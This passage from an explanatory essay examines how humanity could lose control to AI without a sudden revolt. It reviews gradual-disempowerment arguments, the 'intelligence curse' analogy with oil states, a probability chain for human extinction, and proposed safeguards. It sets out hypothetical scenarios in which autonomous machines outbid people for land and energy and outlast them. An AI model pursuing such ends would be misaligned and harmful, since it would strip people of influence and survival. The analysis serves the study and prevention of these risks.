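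If the conditions on learning, goals and supplies all held, people would be unnecessary. That alone wouldn't harm anyone. A retired couple may be unnecessary to the economy and still own a house, vote and call the police. People would be in danger of disappearing only if they had also lost control of machines whose goals didn't include human welfare.

| Do the machines need people? | Can people control them? | Would the machines keep people anyway? | Outcome |
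|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | People stay in charge of machines that depend on them, as now |
| Yes | No | Either | The machines rule over people, but have a reason to keep at least the workers they need |
| Yes, but everyone dies | – | – | Both end, because the machines break down |
| No | Yes | Either | People live on what the machines produce |
| No | No | Yes | People survive on the machines' terms, like Butler's horses and dogs |
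| No | No | No | The machines carry on, and people survive only until the machines take the land, energy or climate they depend on |

A capable AI would try to avoid an outcome in which both humanity and the machines end, so an accident is the more likely cause. An engineered virus might escape, or rival states might fight a war with automated weapons. With enough spare parts in store, the machines could outlast people for some time, but they would eventually fail too, and both would have been passing stages.

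Machines with ample supplies could also stop if nothing directed them to continue. If a plague killed everyone after the machines had become self-sufficient, they would succeed humanity without ever having escaped its control.

Someone who thinks that all five will come true has to believe a chain of claims, and the probability of a chain is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

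where each $p$ is the chance that a condition holds if the ones before it do. With 80 per cent for every condition, the result is 33 per cent. With 50 per cent, it is 3 per cent. The conditions aren't independent, though. An AI company that had automated its whole supply chain would have a lot of money to spend on lawyers, so success with supplies makes a loss of control more likely.

### Losing control without a takeover

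*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control of AI because people and organisations kept choosing the more efficient option. Most stories about losing control involve a sudden revolt, but this could happen without a revolt or a plan.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy something. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of these systems can run without people. For example, a state that starves its farmers soon runs out of food. The influence people have because they are needed is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

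Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done terrible things to the people they depended on. But they claim that this dependence set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse, and that such a system might survive if machines did the work.

### Workers and customers

In the United States, wages have made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People are therefore on both sides of most transactions. For example, a woman can buy coffee because farmers, sailors and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work.

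Companies would have several reasons to replace human workers. A firm that required human approval for every decision would be slower than one that didn't. An employer can copy a good AI worker but has to train each new person separately. The law also adds to the cost of human workers through minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which don't apply to software.

Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations could speed this up. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to spend five years learning Japanese. If many students think the same way, there will soon be fewer human translators, and companies will have to rely on AI even if it isn't quite good enough.

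At first, people might lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy initially makes everything for people, and then its output rises a hundredfold while people's spending only doubles. People would be twice as well off, but only 2 per cent of output would be for them. The rest would be whatever the machines and their operators ordered. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

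In the absolute kind, people can no longer get what they need. Machines might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making some human goods because the market had become too small. People might still get entertainment almost free while struggling to pay for heating.

### Taxpayers and soldiers

States need people to pay taxes, and taxes are easier to collect from people who are productive and reasonably content. Governments also needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, which encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even some dictatorships did this, and in South Korea and Taiwan it helped bring about democracy two generations later.

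Soldiers and police also have to be willing to obey. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Autonomous weapons might do whatever the commander ordered. Automated surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it began.

AI could instead make armies less likely to carry out unlawful orders, because engineers could build weapons that refused such orders more reliably than frightened young conscripts do. But governments choose which weapons to buy, and a government planning a coup would prefer weapons that obeyed.

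Third, states depend on human officials and judges to interpret the law. A tax inspector, for example, can overlook an honest mistake. If AI drafted and applied the laws, they could become so complicated that people would need an AI to tell them what they were allowed to do. Elections might continue much as before, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant.

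### Audiences

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and customs that compete to spread. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. All of them have needed human hosts, which has limited how harmful they could be. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members don't have children, had thousands of followers in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. AI systems could keep such a movement going indefinitely by preaching its ideas, even if no believers raised children.

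One proposed example of an idea that suits machines is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Later models from other companies would adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

The Sydney case shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through the public internet. It is weaker evidence for a culture that could do without people, because people who found Sydney funny or alarming had spread it.

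As with the economy, human culture might thrive and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever and reaches more people, but who have little power over the states around them.

### How one loss leads to another

States regulate companies and public opinion influences both, but influence can also flow in other directions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that one healthy system could correct the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to sway governments and public attitudes. A company that replaced its workers with AI could similarly spend the savings on lobbying for weaker rules about AI and on advertisements that made people comfortable with those rules.

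Attempts to fix one problem can also shift it somewhere else:

| What goes wrong | Remedy | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their wages | The state pays everyone an income | People depend on the state, but the state no longer depends on their taxes |
| AI floods culture with manipulation | The state decides what AI may publish | The state gains power over what people believe |
| The state stops listening | Citizens vote directly on more decisions | Whoever can manipulate opinion gains power over the state |

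A payment to every citizen would therefore be only as secure as the political system behind it. This doesn't prove that the remedies would fail, since a pension also makes people dependent on the state, and most pensioners are better off with one.

In 2024, Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die in the following decade. They might die from pollution, exhausted resources or war once automated industries could sustain themselves.

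If all five conditions had to hold, each would need a probability of about 87 per cent, on average, for the combined probability to reach 50 per cent. Critch could reply that a war might kill everyone before all five were in place. Even so, 50 per cent is a very confident estimate for such a long chain of events.

The last step in the argument, from losing influence to dying out, may be the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose their influence, but that wouldn't automatically kill them. In the past, somebody usually still needed the labour of people without influence. If nobody did, human survival would depend on whether machines and their institutions kept people alive for their own sake, which might take a very small part of the machines' resources.

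### What happens in oil states

No society has yet replaced its workers with AI, but some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use these states to predict how AI would affect other states.

Drago and Laine say that governments and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. Suppose that educating a child costs the state $150,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by a million dollars. With taxes at 30 per cent, the treasury gets $300,000 back, so even a selfish government would build schools. If AI reduced the gain in earnings to $200,000, the treasury would get back only $60,000 and lose money on every pupil. Drago and Laine add that parents may always prefer human teachers, but that this doesn't give anyone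 with money a reason to fund the schools.

The resource curse is economists' term for the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of research arguing that oil makes autocracy, weak institutions and civil war more likely. Prichard, Salardi and Segal, in *ICTD Research In Brief 12*, re-examined the political part of this claim with better data on government revenue and found support for it. But *The Resource Curse* stresses that, after two decades of research, the evidence often conflicts and the curse depends on circumstances.

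Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse has arrived when other governments' revenue looks like that of Norway or the Democratic Republic of Congo. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and Congo gets about a third from mining. But Norway has a savings fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. These examples suggest that the source of a government's money is a poor warning sign unless we also look at who controls it.

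Whether oil harms a country seems to depend in large part on how democratic the country already was. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it discovered oil.

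Dictatorships also vary in how much they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept one ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

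Drago and Laine don't expect the threat of revolt to restrain rulers who have AI. A ruler who gives in to threats can take the concessions back later, and cheap drones and constant surveillance could make revolt hopeless. They also think the resource curse would be worse with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and people still have to pump it. AI keeps improving and might eventually run the oil wells, the army and the tax office.

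The comparison with oil states is limited because some people are still in charge in every oil state. An economy that enriched a thousand owners and abandoned everyone else would be a catastrophe, but those thousand people would still control the machines. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) is mainly worried about this outcome, which he presents as an unlikely but possible extreme. He thinks economic and political elites might see no reason for the mass of people to exist once machines could provide every service more efficiently. Humanity itself would disappear only if the elites also lost control, which could happen if they delegated so many decisions that they could no longer tell what their companies were doing.

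### Owners and voters

The simplest objection is that people can have a claim on what an economy produces without working. Landlords live on rent and shareholders on dividends. If everyone owned part of the machines, wages could fall to nothing and people would still be rich.

However, ownership has protected people poorly during rapid growth. In a 2025 essay that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution, although it started with most of the advantages. If a family's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the economy by 30 per cent, after 20 years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has shrunk to about a seventieth of its original size.

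A modern investor can avoid this by buying a small part of every company, so that the investment grows with the whole market. But this works only if the fastest-growing companies sell shares to the public, and it does nothing for people who have no savings to invest.

Property rights also need enforcement. A share certificate is valuable because a court will recognise it and the police will act on the court's decision. If AI systems replaced both the courts and the police, an owner's claim would depend on whether those systems upheld it. They might well do so, since machines that traded with one another would also need contracts and courts. But a legal system can protect the property of its powerful members and ignore everyone else's, as colonial courts often did.

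An advantage of votes is that everybody has one. Drago and Laine worry that competition would make voters' demands too expensive, because a country that paid its citizens a generous income would fall behind one that spent the money on more machines. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and co-authors argue that states have to adopt whatever social structure keeps them competitive. For example, bronze weapons were scarce and favoured a small elite of charioteers, but iron was common enough to arm whole populations, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

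How much a generous country would fall behind depends mostly on when it pays. Let the machines earn 30 per cent a year if their owners reinvest everything, and let a rival country do exactly that:

| Share of output paid to citizens | Growth per year | How much larger the rival becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 3.4 times as large after 10 years |
| 1% | 29.7% | 12% larger after 50 years |

The first row shows roughly what a country might face early on, when supporting everyone takes a large part of its output. After the economy had grown a hundredfold, 1 per cent of its output would give people as much as the whole economy used to produce. Competition is therefore a strong reason to fear the transition, but a much weaker reason to expect that a rich machine economy couldn't afford to support people. People could still be denied that support. As Drago and Laine point out, neither greed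 nor rivalry between states stops at any particular level of wealth.

### Pensioners and children

Rich countries already support tens of millions of people who don't work. Most pensioners will never be economically useful again, and nobody proposes to get rid of them.

This is good evidence that usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people, but pensioners and children are special cases. Today's workers expect to grow old themselves, so they have a selfish reason to defend pensions, and children will work later. People whose disabilities prevent them from ever working are a better comparison. Many states support them too, presumably because other people care about them, though often not very well.

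In all these cases, however, the people who pay have jobs and votes, and some of their relatives are among those they support. The evidence is therefore encouraging about a future in which some humans control the machines and the rest depend on them. It is much less informative about institutions run by AI, whose managers would have no relatives among the people they support.

### AI on people's side

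If developers manage to build AI that reliably does what its users want, people could use it to defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests in negotiations that are too fast or complicated for them to follow.

But they don't think loyal AI would be enough. Suppose a tenant asks an AI to fight an eviction, and the landlord's AI is just as loyal to the landlord. The result depends on the law and on who can afford more computing power, so a tenant with no income is likely to lose. Millions of tenants could lose their homes this way even though every AI did what its user wanted.

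Loyal AI might do more good as an adviser. It could warn citizens early that they were losing influence, work out which laws would prevent this, and help millions of people agree on them. Because the disempowerment is gradual, there is time for such warnings. This seems the best answer to Kulveit and colleagues, since much of their scenario depends on people failing to notice the danger or to coordinate.

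Understanding a problem better wouldn't remove the incentives that cause it. People have known for decades how burning coal affects the climate, and they still burn a great deal of it, because each country gains from its own coal and shares the damage with everyone else. Drago and Laine accept that AI might eventually allow much better coordination, but they expect it to replace workers first.

Developers could also build AI that refused to help anyone, even its owner, strip people of their rights. Such an AI would protect people whether or not they could pay. But its owner couldn't fully control it, so people would have to trust the values its developers had given it.

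### Rules that could outlast wages

People's current protections mostly developed while their work was valuable, and some of the proposed replacements would still depend on its being valuable. Drago and Laine want developers to build technologies that keep people economically relevant long after AGI, so that governments still have a reason to invest in them. If Restrepo is right that labour's share of income will shrink towards zero, this would probably work only for a while, though that time could be very valuable for setting up something better.

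Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They regard such limits as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them, and the only country with strict rules might lose influence to one that had none. They also propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Carvalho puts more weight on competition policy, because any government would find it hard to resist a few companies that controlled most of the world's thinking.

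A public fund like Norway's doesn't depend on anyone's wages. If it owned part of every AI company, its value would rise as AI took over more work. At a withdrawal rate of 3 per cent, $300,000 per person provides $9,000 a year, and the payment would grow with the fund. But a parliament can abolish such a fund, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might do so. The fund would be safer if many separate bodies had to agree before anyone could use the money, and safer still if citizens held their shares directly.

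Owners would also have to be able to refuse to sell. In Ely and Szentes's model, people owned every power station and still ended up with nothing, because they kept selling electricity to whichever machines would pay for it. Owners who could agree to cut off the power would be in a stronger position, if they still had people or loyal machines able to shut it off.

It may be hard to persuade anyone to prepare in time. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If that happened, people would have the most power to demand lasting protection while their pay was rising and the danger seemed remote.
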